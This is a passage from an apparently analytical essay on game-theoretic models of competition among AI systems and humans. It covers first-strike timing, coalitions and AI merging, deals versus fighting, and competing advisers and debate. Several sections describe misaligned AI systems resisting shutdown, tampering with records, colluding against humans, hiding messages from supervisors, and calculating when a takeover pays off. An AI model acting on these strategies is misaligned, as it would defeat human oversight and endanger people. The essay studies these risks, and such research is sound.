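However, no country makes everything it needs, and semiconductors especially depend on suppliers in many countries. Davidson accepts that cutting off trade would be expensive but doubts this would stop a determined leader. If every economy shrank to a third of its size, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. And if output were doubling every year or faster, the country's economy would soon recover.

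If 51 of 100 equal parties can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winning 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Parties that foresee this might prefer not to form a bloc at all. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, or a single government could keep its own country from splitting.

### Whether laggards can copy the leader

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that technology spreads. Countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to discover, which is partly how Japan and China grew so quickly in the 20th century. To hold its technology back, a leading country would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad. Davidson imagines American AI systems instructing workers in German factories, because many of the workers and machines are there, and the new robots would then be built in Germany. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably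 outgrow the rest only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself.

A commenter on the essay thought this underestimated the effect of speed. If the leader's AI systems made progress at 100 times the normal pace, a product would be obsolete by the time people elsewhere had spent months taking it apart and working out how to make it. Spying would also become harder, since few humans would know anything worth stealing. Davidson replied that the others would have AI systems too, perhaps a few months behind, which would speed up copying. The commenter answered that during very rapid progress, a six-month lag might still mean working at a hundredth of the leader's speed. Davidson agreed that copying might well be too slow then, but expected companies with hard-to-replace equipment and knowledge to demand a large share of the gains in return for their help.

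Much of this disagreement is about whether AI progress would level off before the physical economy had finished growing. If it did, laggards could get equally good AI while there were still factories to build.

Even a temporary lead could have permanent effects if the leader used it to claim something that others could not later take from it. Resources in space are one example, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that had 90% of world output when space became accessible might claim 90% of the solar system's resources and keep them after losing its technological advantage. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources.

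A country is a poor model of an AI system because it contains millions of people and companies with different aims. A single company resembles an AI system more closely and could more easily refuse trades that helped its rivals. Davidson estimates that the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would pass that in nine months, at $512 trillion. Davidson originally thought such fast growth unlikely, expecting each doubling to take about a year immediately after AGI, but later came to see monthly doubling as more plausible if AI systems first improved themselves further. The company would also have to keep a monopoly on the best AI, and a government would have strong reasons to intervene.

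### Striking before a rival can defend itself

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft called *The Polarity Problem*, model a contest that depends on timing rather than size. Two AI systems go through the same development, one later than the other. Once it is capable enough, the leader starts preparing an attack that would permanently disempower any rival without a defence. The laggard starts preparing a defence when it reaches the same point. Three lengths of time determine the result:

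- AT, the time the leader needs to develop its attack.
- DT, the time the laggard needs to develop its defence.
- LT, the laggard's lag behind the leader.

The leader wins if AT < LT + DT. The time each system takes to become capable cancels out because it is the same for both.

The leader is almost certain to win if the expected lag is 60 days, the attack takes about 6 days and the defence takes about 3. If the lag is 15 days and the attack takes 30, the laggard's defence, which still takes about 3 days, is ready on about day 18, long before the attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the leader's chance of winning in that case at about 0.3%, allowing for some uncertainty about each length of time.

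The condition favours attack, because the laggard has to make up for its late start. If the leader can develop its attack in less time than the lag, it wins however quickly the laggard can develop a defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that attacks are also quicker to develop than defences, at least in cybersecurity when investment is low. If attacker and defender each find one flaw in a system, they have probably found different ones, in which case the attack succeeds. With enough investment, the defender can find and fix nearly all the flaws, and the advantage may shift to the defender.

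A system that could win won't necessarily attack. In later versions of the model, each system weighs its chance of success against the harm it would suffer if it failed, such as retaliation or lost trade. If failure would do it no harm, any chance of success is enough reason to attack. Attack is less attractive when a system doesn't know whether it is the leader, because another system might strike first, which makes defence more valuable. It is also less attractive when there are many rivals, because a system has to defeat all of them to end up alone, while any one of them might attack it.

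The mere possibility of a strike can also decide a contest between equals. Suppose A can strike first, and B gets the chance only if A doesn't. Whoever strikes has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both. If neither strikes, each has an even chance of winning. B values its own victory at 3 and anything else at 0. A values its own victory at 3, B's at 2, and destruction at 0.

If the button reaches B, B will press it, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, more than the 1.5 it expects from an even chance. A can predict this, so passing the button on is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing it is worth 1.8 to A, but surrendering at once is worth 2. So A surrenders, even though it has the first turn and is as strong as B, because it dislikes destruction more than B does and values victory less. The payoffs are not constant-sum, so Taylor's theorem doesn't apply.

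### Acting before new rivals appear

In another simple model, an AI system decides when to try to take over, knowing that other systems with incompatible goals keep appearing. To succeed, it must defeat humanity and then the other AI systems. Its chance of defeating humanity, *P*, grows as it gathers knowledge and resources. If there are *N* equally strong systems, including itself, its overall chance of success is *P*/*N*.

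Suppose *P* starts at 1% and doubles every year, while *N* starts at 1 and grows by half each year. Waiting raises the system's overall chance until *P* reaches 100%, which takes between six and seven years. By then there are about 15 systems, so the chance is about 7%. After that, waiting only adds rivals, so the system should act immediately.

With the growth rates swapped, *P* grows by half each year while *N* doubles. The overall chance then falls by a quarter every year, so the system's best choice is to attack at once, with a 1% chance of success. A system that improves slowly therefore has more reason to act rashly than one that improves quickly. If many systems were in this position, people would probably see a series of failed attacks long before a successful one.

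A system might also try to delay rivals, for example by sabotaging their developers. Its own successors count as rivals if their goals differ from its own. If one system came close to winning, the others would have reason to help humanity stop it.

In the waiting model, more rivals encourage early attack, whereas Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that more rivals encourage defence. The results differ because systems in the waiting model cannot defend themselves and can only choose when to attack. A system that could protect itself against later arrivals would lose much less by waiting. The model also assumes that only one goal can win in the end, which rules out deals that might avoid a fight.

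### Whether anyone can copy a first strike

A commenter on Christiano's essay objected that copying an opponent's strategy is useless if the opponent can eliminate you first. In a gunfight, for example, the slower gunfighter is shot before he can copy the winning strategy of shooting first. The commenter thought that attack was now so much easier than defence that a hostile group with even 0.25% of the world's resources would probably win.

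The reply was that strategy-stealing only requires that the other side have an equally good strategy available, which it could work out in advance. For example, if shooting first is the best plan, both gunfighters can know that before the duel.

This answers the objection as it applies to imitation, but not the problem of an attacker that stays hidden until it strikes. A system that gets a dangerous ability months before anyone else can also make moves that others can't yet match. In both cases the two sides have different options, so the game is no longer symmetric.

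Paarporn and Marden's survey includes a result on how a small attacker could beat a much larger defender. The defender must hold every one of *n* weak points, while the attacker needs to break only one. Under General Lotto rules, the defender does as badly as if the attacker had *n* times its actual resources. If the defender has 99% of the resources and the attacker has 1%, the defender's probability of holding every point is about 95% with 10 weak points, just under 50% with 100, and about 10% with 500.

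The same formula is far worse for the minority if the majority attacks first. A hostile group with 1% of the resources and 100 weak points of its own would almost never survive. So attacking first works better for the majority than for the minority, provided the majority can find its target in time.

### How large the leads are now

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the gap between the best proprietary models and the best open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. For each open model, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka found when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score on an index of AI progress. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2,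 scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the proprietary models.

Other measures show similar gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open models had lagged by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag on cybersecurity, which is closer to what the first-strike models are about.

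These figures don't measure the gap between the leading proprietary systems, which may be smaller. They may also understate how far ahead the leader is, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes.

The advantage of a three-month lead depends on how fast resources grow. If resources double every year and a rival is 93 days behind on the same path, the leader has about 54% of their combined total. If resources double every month, it has about 89%. So a lag that stays the same in days can mean a growing lead in resources. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a leader 93 days ahead would win, whatever the laggard did, if it could prepare a decisive attack in less time than that. But the lag in their model is between two systems that are both capable of such an attack, and a difference in benchmark scores is only a rough guide to that lag.

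### What rising returns do to majorities and minorities

Returns rise with size both in a Tullock contest with γ above 1 and under accelerating growth. This helps a majority that acts together. Taylor's Theorem 1 describes an extreme case, in which any coalition of more than half the players can take nearly everything. A minority cannot expect to keep its share when returns rise with size. If AI systems held 60% of the resources and humans 40%, humans could expect 23% of the influence at γ = 3 and less than 2% at γ = 10, even if they made no mistakes.

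How the majority organises itself matters just as much. In a Tullock contest with more than two contestants, each contestant's chance of winning is its resources raised to the power γ, divided by the sum of all contestants' resources, each raised to the power γ. Suppose a unified AI system has 10% of the resources and humans have 90%.

| How the humans are organised | AI's chance at γ = 1 | AI's chance at γ = 3 |
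|---|---|---|
| 90 groups with 1% each | 10% | 92% |
| 9 groups with 10% each | 10% | 10% |
| One group with 90% | 10% | 0.1% |

The middle row shows the strategy behind Taylor's Theorem 2. This strategy secures the humans 90% for any value of γ. With rising returns, the humans get nearly everything if they unite. If they instead split into groups that are each smaller than the AI system, the AI system will probably win, even though it holds only a tenth of the resources.

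## The view that AI systems will make deals instead of fighting

Most of the contests described so far end in a fight, which uses up weapons and wrecks data centres that the winner would have wanted. Rivals who can foresee this damage have a reason to agree on how to divide what they are competing for instead of fighting over it.

Suppose again that two AI systems, A and B, want the same stock of computing power. A fight would destroy a fifth of the stock, and A would have a 60% chance of winning the rest. By fighting, A expects to get 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the original stock, and B expects 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%. If each cares only about its expected share, any division that gives A between 48% and 68% is better for both than fighting.

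The range is 20 points wide because the fight would destroy 20% of the stock. Relative strength determines where the range lies. In a Tullock contest at γ = 3, a 60:40 lead would give A a 77% chance of winning, and the range would run from about 62% to 82%. A peaceful deal can therefore be nearly as unequal as the fight it replaces. Either side can also shift the range by threatening to destroy more, as the minority does in Christiano's example.

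Bargaining theory offers ways to pick one division from the range. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) describes the method John Nash proposed in 1950. It picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each side would get without a deal. Here each side gets half of the 20 points the deal saves, so A ends with 58% and B with 42%. A later version gives more to the side with more bargaining power, which might come from patience or speed. With three quarters of the bargaining power, A would get 15 of the 20 points and end with 63%.

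The two might still fight if they disagreed about who would win. If A put its chances at 80%, it would accept no less than 64% of the stock. If B put its own chances at 50%, it would accept no less than 40%, and the two demands would add up to 104%.

### Merging into one agent

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) argued that AI systems might cooperate much more easily than people do. Two companies can cooperate by trading or merging. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with what each doesn't know about the other. Merging avoids some of these problems but adds others, because the people who run a company don't fully share its goals.

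Two AI systems could merge without that drawback. They would build a third AI whose goal was a weighted average of their own, check during construction that it had that goal, and hand over everything they knew and owned. Dai thought this check would be much easier than finding out what code an existing AI is running.

If Dai is right, a whole society of AI systems might merge voluntarily into a singleton. Systems that couldn't merge might instead rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal and have a trusted third party verify the change. Dai noted that this process might stop when only two groups were left, because no trusted third party would remain.

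AI systems that merge still have to agree on the new AI's goal, and a weighted average of their goals may not divide resources in proportion to the weights. Suppose A and B each value computing power in proportion to how much of it serves their own goal, and they give A's goal a weight of 0.58 and B's a weight of 0.42. The new AI would get the highest weighted total by using all its computing power for A's goal, leaving B with nothing. If each system's payoff were instead the logarithm of its share, returns would diminish and the same weights would produce a 58:42 split. Systems with proportional values would have to write the split into the goal itself, or hold a lottery that gave B a 42% chance of setting the goal.

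Sceptics doubt that a neural network contains a goal that anyone could extract and average with another system's. They also argue that software may be able to break agreements more easily than people can, because it can copy itself out of reach of punishment. One reply is that systems with separable goals would gain so much from merging that they would outcompete the rest, provided they were nearly as capable in other ways. Current AI systems cannot merge like this, and the ability to coordinate may improve only gradually.

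The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live safely among far more capable AI systems, like retirees in a foreign country, as long as the AI systems respected human property under the same laws that kept the peace among themselves. In a later essay, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that AI systems that kept the peace by merging would not need those laws, so humans could not count on them for protection.

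The other consequence is that a corrigible AI system could hardly merge with one that refused human control, because the two would disagree about whether humans should be able to shut down the merged system. The corrigible system would then miss the gains from merging and might fall behind.

### Alliances that leave humans out

Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that people would probably fail if they tried to play AI systems with different goals off against each other, for instance by having each one supervise the others. The systems would have no loyalty to each other, but each could do better by joining the rest against humans and dividing the gains. The essay gives three ways they might do this.

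- Very capable systems may come to reason alike. Each could then predict the others well enough to cooperate without exchanging a message.
- They could plan to build a successor with a weighted sum of their goals, as Dai proposed, once humans were out of the way. People who had not solved alignment could not join, because they could neither write down their own values nor check whether the successor had them.
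- They could hide messages in ordinary text or code that human supervisors would read without noticing anything.

Ruthenis considers all of these plausible but unnecessary. Powerful parties often cooperate against weaker ones despite hating each other, and the essay argues that this is because they talk to each other far more than to the weaker ones. In its example, a tribe offers to help one colonial power against another. The two powers meet constantly, while the tribe meets each of them only occasionally. By the time one power has considered the tribe's offer, its rival has learned of it and made a better one.

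A critic replied that AI systems partly aligned with humans would naturally form a coalition around human interests, as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War. Misaligned systems might band together in response. The critic was disputing Ruthenis's starting assumption that none of the systems cares about people.

Frequent talks explain which systems would take part in the deal, but not why they would keep to it once the alliance had won and humans were gone. Ruthenis acknowledges that each system might try to sabotage the shared successor in its own favour, but expects them to cope with this at least as well as humans cope with international treaties.

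AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a fictional scenario with such an alliance. Agent-4, a misaligned system at the leading American AI company, expects its developers to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The copy reaches Deep-1, a misaligned system that largely runs a Chinese company. Agent-4 has better algorithms, while Deep-1 has computing power. They agree on "something akin to a 'corporate merger'", in which hundreds of thousands of copies of the two systems form one interdependent entity so that neither can defect.

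The scenario shows what an alliance might look like, but its plot is invented, so it is not evidence that one would form. In the same story, another system helps humans against a rival. Elara-3, built by a different company, examines Agent-4 for the US government and becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is misaligned. Human experts are unsure because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, but the president still orders it shut down.

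### Promises that stop paying

A deal that both sides prefer today may not survive a change in their strength. Suppose A's chance of beating B is 60% now but will be 90% next year, a fight in either year would destroy a fifth of the stock, and both care only about the final division. A offers B a permanent 35%, which is more than the 32% B expects from fighting now. Next year, however, A could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% from a fight, so it would no longer accept the 65% that the deal leaves it. B can foresee that it will then get at most 28%, so it does better to fight now and expect 32%.

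Mohseni takes from research on the causes of war the idea that a party whose power is rising cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. In this case the side that is falling behind attacks, whereas in the first-strike models the leader usually does.

If A could bind itself to the 35%, neither side would want to fight. Merging would bind it, because A would give up the computing power it needed to break its word. But A and B would have to hand over their resources at a matching pace, or one could back out while it was stronger.

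### A coalition that removes its strongest rival

In *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) studied what happens when players cannot make binding promises about the future. They had juntas and political committees in mind, but the players could also be AI systems. Each player has a fixed amount of power, and a group's power is the sum of its members' power.

1. Any group with more than half of the power of the remaining players can remove the others.
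2. Players who are out of the game never come back.
3. The winners can then remove some of their own members in the same way.
4. When no group wants to remove anyone else, the remaining players divide the prize in proportion to their power. They cannot bind themselves to any other division.

In this game, a pair lasts only if its members have exactly equal power. If A has a power of 3 and B has 4, B has more than half of the pair's power, so it can remove A and take the whole prize.

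Larger groups can be stable because pairs are unstable. Suppose A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5. None has more than half of the total, so none can win alone. Any two could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker, so the weaker refuses to take part.

If D joins with a power of 10, it is twice as strong as anyone else, but A, B and C have 12 between them and can remove it. D cannot prevent this by offering to join two of them against the third. They know that D would remove them both afterwards, because its 10 is more than any two of them have together. A, B and C have no special reason to trust each other either, but none of them can gain by breaking up the trio.

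| Player | Power | Share if all four stay | Share once D is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 14% | 25% |
| B | 4 | 18% | 33% |
| C | 5 | 23% | 42% |
| D | 10 | 45% | 0% |

The strongest player doesn't always lose. If the powers are 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three weakest players together again have more power than the strongest. But once the strongest was gone, the player with 7 could remove the players with 2 and 4, so those two won't join that coalition. Instead, the players with 4, 7 and 10 form the stable trio and remove the player with 2.

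This gives AI systems a reason to ally against humans even without shared reasoning or secret messages. If humans had a power of 10 and three AI systems had 3, 4 and 5, the AI systems would remove the humans although none could trust the others' promises. With the other set of powers, humans would survive if they were the strongest player and lose everything if they were the weakest. Humans' safety therefore depends on the exact balance of power, and gaining power can make them less safe. A stable coalition of this kind also becomes unstable if it gains or loses a single member.

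If D could make binding commitments, it could promise A 30% of the prize, more than the 25% that A gets in the trio. A and D would have a combined power of 13, against 9 for B and C. D would then need only one partner, though the result would be hard to predict because B and C could make A a better offer.

D could also commit by permanently giving up power, a possibility that Acemoglu and colleagues mention. If D cut its power to 4.5, A and B would rather share the prize with D than with C, because D would now take a smaller share. A, B and D would then remove C, and D would get 39% instead of nothing.

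### A prisoner's dilemma between humans and AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use a simpler game between humans and a misaligned AI. Each can attack or ignore the other. Attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it to have different goals when humans do it, and means permanently preventing humans from pursuing their own goals when the AI does it. In the table, the humans' payoff comes first.

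| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

As in any prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack, and each gets 1,000 when it could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. The numbers are illustrative, but the reasoning behind them starts from present law, under which the company that built the AI owns it. The company would want to replace the AI with a better-aligned one. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist, and governments would then side with the company. The model covers AI systems with roughly human abilities. Much stronger systems might not need anything from people or have anything to fear from them.

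Both sides would bind themselves to peace if they could, and each would gain 2,000. But no court could enforce such a treaty, because a successful attack would leave no victim to bring a case.

A legal right for the AI not to be deleted might help a little. In one version of the model, humans exploit the AI but have to leave it with 1,500, and keep 3,500 themselves. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, and humans do better by exploiting it than by ignoring it. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there isn't enough to meet both conditions, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and humans would need more than 3,000. Humans could also withdraw the right later, and an AI that expected this would attack anyway.

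Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. For instance, people might provide computing power in return for a cure for a disease. Each contract is small enough for a court to enforce and leaves both sides better off. Because both sides can expect many more such exchanges, peace is more valuable to them than war.

For trade to make peace possible in the table, it would have to add more than 2,000 to what each side gets from mutual peace. If it added 2,500, each side would get 5,500 from peace, and neither would want to attack a peaceful partner for 5,000. But mutual attack would still be an equilibrium, because a side that expected an attack would do better by attacking too. Peace would therefore also require each side to expect the other to be peaceful.

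### When an AI would rather tax than steal

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, starts with an AI that does not care about people and wants their zinc to make paperclips. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it, and it buys if humans can credibly punish theft. Thompson then removes the humans' protections one at a time.

Suppose an AI becomes too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move some of their production to a rival's territory, so the AI limits what it takes in order to keep them. If they cannot leave, the AI may still prefer taxing them to taking everything, because people who lose everything produce less afterwards.

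Let *S* be what the AI gets by seizing everything now, *s* what it then gets in each later period, and *T* what it gets in every period by taxing. The AI's discount factor, δ, is higher the more patient it is. It prefers taxing, or is indifferent, when

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose seizure brings the AI 100 now and 20 in each later period, while taxes bring in 60 every period. The AI taxes if its discount factor, δ, is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, since it could keep backups of itself and last indefinitely.

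In Thompson's view, the worst outcome for humans occurs only if they cannot credibly punish the AI, they cannot escape to a rival, and the AI is short-sighted. Even an AI with only one chance to steal might trade. If people produced only enough to live on, the AI would find little to take and would have to pay in advance to get more.

The argument works only if taxing people brings in more per period than the AI could get after robbing them. If the AI could run the mines with robots and get 80 per period, seizing them would be better however patient it was. Thompson replies that even an AI that is better than people at mining would leave the mining to them, because it would have more valuable uses for its computing power. That may protect the value of human labour, but an AI could also want the land and energy that people use. The possibility of escape would also disappear if the AI systems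 colluded.

Avoiding the worst outcome is also a low standard. Thompson acknowledges that the same reasoning applies to slavery, in which the AI would feed and educate people so that they produce more.

Being able to make binding commitments would help both people and AI systems. People will not punish a theft if punishing it would harm them more than the theft did, and an AI that knows this will steal. If people could commit to punishing theft anyway, an AI weak enough to be punished would trade instead. A stronger AI might gain by binding itself to a fixed tax rate, because people who trusted the commitment would produce more for it to tax.

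### When humans have little left to offer

Trade protects people only while an AI needs something from them. Mohseni asks how long people would remain at least as well off as they were before AI. A deal could be better for them than fighting and still not meet that standard. If people would lose their land or energy by refusing a deal, they might accept one that left them worse off than if AI had never existed.

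In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, and AI makes the resources humans hold more productive. If resources become four times as productive, humans need only a quarter of them to be as well off as before. If the AI could achieve 60% of its full output without humans, it would give up as much as 40% of the resources to keep their help, so both sides could do better than without each other. If it could achieve 80% alone, it would give up at most 20%, which is less than the quarter humans need.

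An AI that needed no help from humans would still make concessions to avoid damage, but in this example humans would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of its output. Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will depend less on humans and any damage they can do will matter less to it. Once that happens, only an AI that cared about people would leave them as well off as before.

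If humans secured an enforceable promise while the AI still depended on them, they could in principle keep their share. Without one, the AI would have reason to renegotiate as it came to depend on them less. This limits what Salib and Goldstein's contracts can achieve, because a contract protects trades that both sides still want but doesn't give a self-sufficient AI a reason to make new ones.

### The gain from confronting humans

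Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AI would gain by seizing control. The AI receives a reward of 1 in each period that it runs. If it cooperates, humans shut it down with probability *p* after each period. If it confronts them, it pays a cost *C* and gets no reward in the first period, but nobody can shut it down afterwards. With discount factor δ, its gain from confrontation is

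δ/(1 − δ) − *C* − 1/(1 − δ(1 − *p*)).

The first term is the value of running forever from the next period on, and the last is the value of cooperating under the risk of shutdown. With δ = 0.99 and a 1% risk per period, running forever is worth 99 and cooperating is worth about 50. The AI gains from confrontation if it loses less than about 49 periods of reward in the conflict. With δ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, the limit falls to about 3.7 periods. With δ = 0.5 and a 50% risk, the AI would not confront humans even if it lost nothing by doing so. Patience makes an AI more dangerous in this model, unlike in Thompson's, where it restrains the AI.

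Saklakov then lets humans respond. If confronting humans wouldn't leave the AI worse off, humans who know this do better to shut it down first, so no stable peace exists. If confrontation would leave the AI worse off, both sides can safely cooperate.

The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If failure meant shutdown, an AI with δ = 0.99 and a 1% shutdown risk would need about a 51% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile, even one with no other downside. The model also includes only one AI. Saklakov conjectures that if there were several, one that stood to gain from confrontation could draw the others into conflict.

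If humans could commit to not shutting the AI down, it would have a large effect, because the risk of shutdown is the AI's main reason for confrontation. With a binding, permanent commitment, cooperating would be worth 100 to the patient AI and confrontation at most 99. Humans might not have to rule out shutdown entirely. If the AI lost 10 periods' worth of reward by confronting humans, cutting the shutdown risk from 1% to 0.1% per period would be enough to make it cooperate.

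But the promise would remove a safeguard that humans need if the AI turns out to be more dangerous than they thought. They would then be tempted to break the promise, which would make it hard to believe. Humans would be safer if the AI bound itself never to seize control, but they would have to check that the commitment was real. Saklakov warns that working out what a complex AI stands to gain from confrontation may take more computation than anyone can manage.

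## The view that rivalry between AI systems can serve the people they advise

AI systems can also gain influence by changing what people decide. For example, AI advisers with different goals may compete over what a doctor believes, even though the doctor still chooses the treatment. Christiano lists persuasion among the strategies that people may be unable to copy, but he also co-wrote one of the main proposals for making rival AI systems useful to the people they try to persuade. It relies on the idea that when one adviser misleads someone, another may gain by telling that person the truth.

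### A judge with two biased advisers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a court case. A judge must convict or acquit a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3. Two AI advisers know whether the defendant is guilty. One always prefers conviction and the other acquittal, though each gets more from its preferred verdict when that verdict is correct.

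| Verdict | Defendant | Prosecution adviser's payoff | Defence adviser's payoff | Judge's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convict | Guilty | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Convict | Innocent | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Acquit | Guilty | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Acquit | Innocent | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Neither adviser shares the judge's goal, but in every row their payoffs add up to the judge's.

Suppose first that each adviser ignores the other. The prosecution adviser reveals nothing, because a judge without information will convict. The defence adviser calls every innocent defendant innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. A defendant it calls innocent is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge acquits when the odds are even. Correct verdicts every time would give the judge an average payoff of 2. With this advice the judge gets 5/3, the same as from convicting everyone, so the advice does not help.

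Once the advisers take each other into account, this is no longer an equilibrium. The prosecution adviser gets 2/3 on average but could get 4/3 by telling the judge the truth. That would lower the defence adviser's payoff from 1 to 2/3 and raise the judge's to 2.

The same reasoning rules out every equilibrium in which the judge gets less than 2. Either adviser could raise the judge's payoff to 2 by revealing everything. The advisers' payoffs would then also add up to 2, which is more than before, so at least one of them would gain by doing it.

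### Who moves when, and what the user knows

The general model has one user and any number of advisers.

1. The advisers' developers each choose a conversation rule, which fixes how their adviser will respond to anything the user says. They all choose at the same time.
2. The user sees these rules and decides how to question the advisers and how to act on their answers.
3. Chance determines the facts of the case. The user observes some of them and the advisers observe others.
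4. The user talks to each adviser privately for a set number of rounds.
5. The user acts, and everyone receives a payoff that depends on the action and the facts.

The user therefore knows how each adviser behaves and how likely the various facts are, but has to work out from what the advisers say what they have observed.

The model's main assumption is about the advisers' goals taken together. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's payoff from action *a* when the facts are *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be adviser *i*'s payoff, both on a scale from 0 to 1. There must be weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every set of facts

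|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε.

The convex hull of the advisers' goals is the set of all their weighted averages. The condition requires one of these averages to come within ε of the user's goal, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any choice. Nobody needs to know the weights. In the court case, equal weights give half of the judge's payoff, which ranks the verdicts in the same order as the full payoff.

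### How much the user can lose

Collina and colleagues compare the user's payoff with what a single, perfectly aligned adviser would provide. Their first theorem shows that the user's payoff in every Nash equilibrium is at most 2ε below that benchmark. If an aligned adviser would give the user 0.90 and ε is 0.05, the user gets at least 0.80. The theorem requires that an aligned adviser could lead the user to the best action given everything that either of them has observed.

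A second theorem covers a less calculating user, who honestly reports an estimate of each action's value in every round and usually picks the action that looks best. The possible loss is larger for this user. The theorem also requires the user's information to overlap with the advisers' information, so that having one makes the other less valuable.

In the third version, the user tests all the advisers and then consults only the best one. The loss is again at most 2ε, and this holds without assuming anything about how much an aligned adviser could convey. A rejected adviser's payoff still depends on what the user does, so it has reason to offer a rule that is better for both itself and the user if it can.

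### Experiments with competing advisers

The first set of experiments tested whether a mix of advisers can match a user's goal better than any one of them. Collina and colleagues had a language model score 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person would, and treated those scores as the user's. The same model also played 100 advisers, each given a differently worded version of the instructions. The best weighted mix of all 100 had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser. For film ratings, where the target was the average rating by real people, the reduction was about 71%. A simple average of the advisers' film ratings did worse than the best single adviser, so the improvement depended on finding suitable weights. Mixes of nine language models' answers to opinion polls also matched individual respondents better than any one model did.

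These results only partly support the assumption, because squared error measures how well a mix fits on average, and the theorems require a close fit for every action and every set of facts.

The second set calculated equilibria for small games in which the user picks one of up to six advisers. The user's payoff sometimes equalled the guaranteed level but never fell below it. In most games, adding a second adviser significantly improved the payoff. The advisers were tables of payoffs, so the calculations are weak evidence of how language models would behave.

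The model also requires the user to draw correct conclusions from everything the advisers say, and the developers to reach an equilibrium that may be very hard to compute. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) challenges another assumption, that advisers can commit to a conversation rule. Deployed language models usually cannot bind themselves to a policy that outsiders can verify, and without commitment even a small bias can make advice vague. Suppose the right choice is a number between 0 and 1, and a lone adviser always wants the user to go 0.12 too high. The adviser can credibly communicate only whether the number is above or below 0.26. With a bias of 0.01, it could distinguish seven ranges.

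Collina and colleagues argue that commitment is a reasonable assumption because a developer trains a model at great expense and then deploys it with fixed weights. They accept that the assumption may fit less well as AI systems gain more memory and change over time.

### Debate as a symmetric game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had earlier proposed a simpler contest for training AI systems. Two copies of a system each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Each copy tries only to maximise its chance of winning, whereas Collina and colleagues' advisers care about what the user does. The two copies' chances of winning add up to 1, so the game is unit-sum. It is also symmetric if speaking first brings no advantage.

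Equal skill between the debaters doesn't by itself favour the truth, since two equally matched liars would each win half of their debates. The proposal therefore assumes that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, each copy does best by being honest.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge could catch a lie. One debater states how many primes there are below a billion, which the judge can't check. The debater must also state how many are in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent points to it. After about 30 such steps, they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can test. In theory, optimal debate lets a judge who can do only quick calculations settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems mentioned earlier in connection with Hex. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes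 formal versions in which the debater with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even if its computing time is limited.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small test in which the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debaters chose the pixels. The researchers left open whether lies are harder to defend when people argue in ordinary language.

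### Whether the truth is easier to defend

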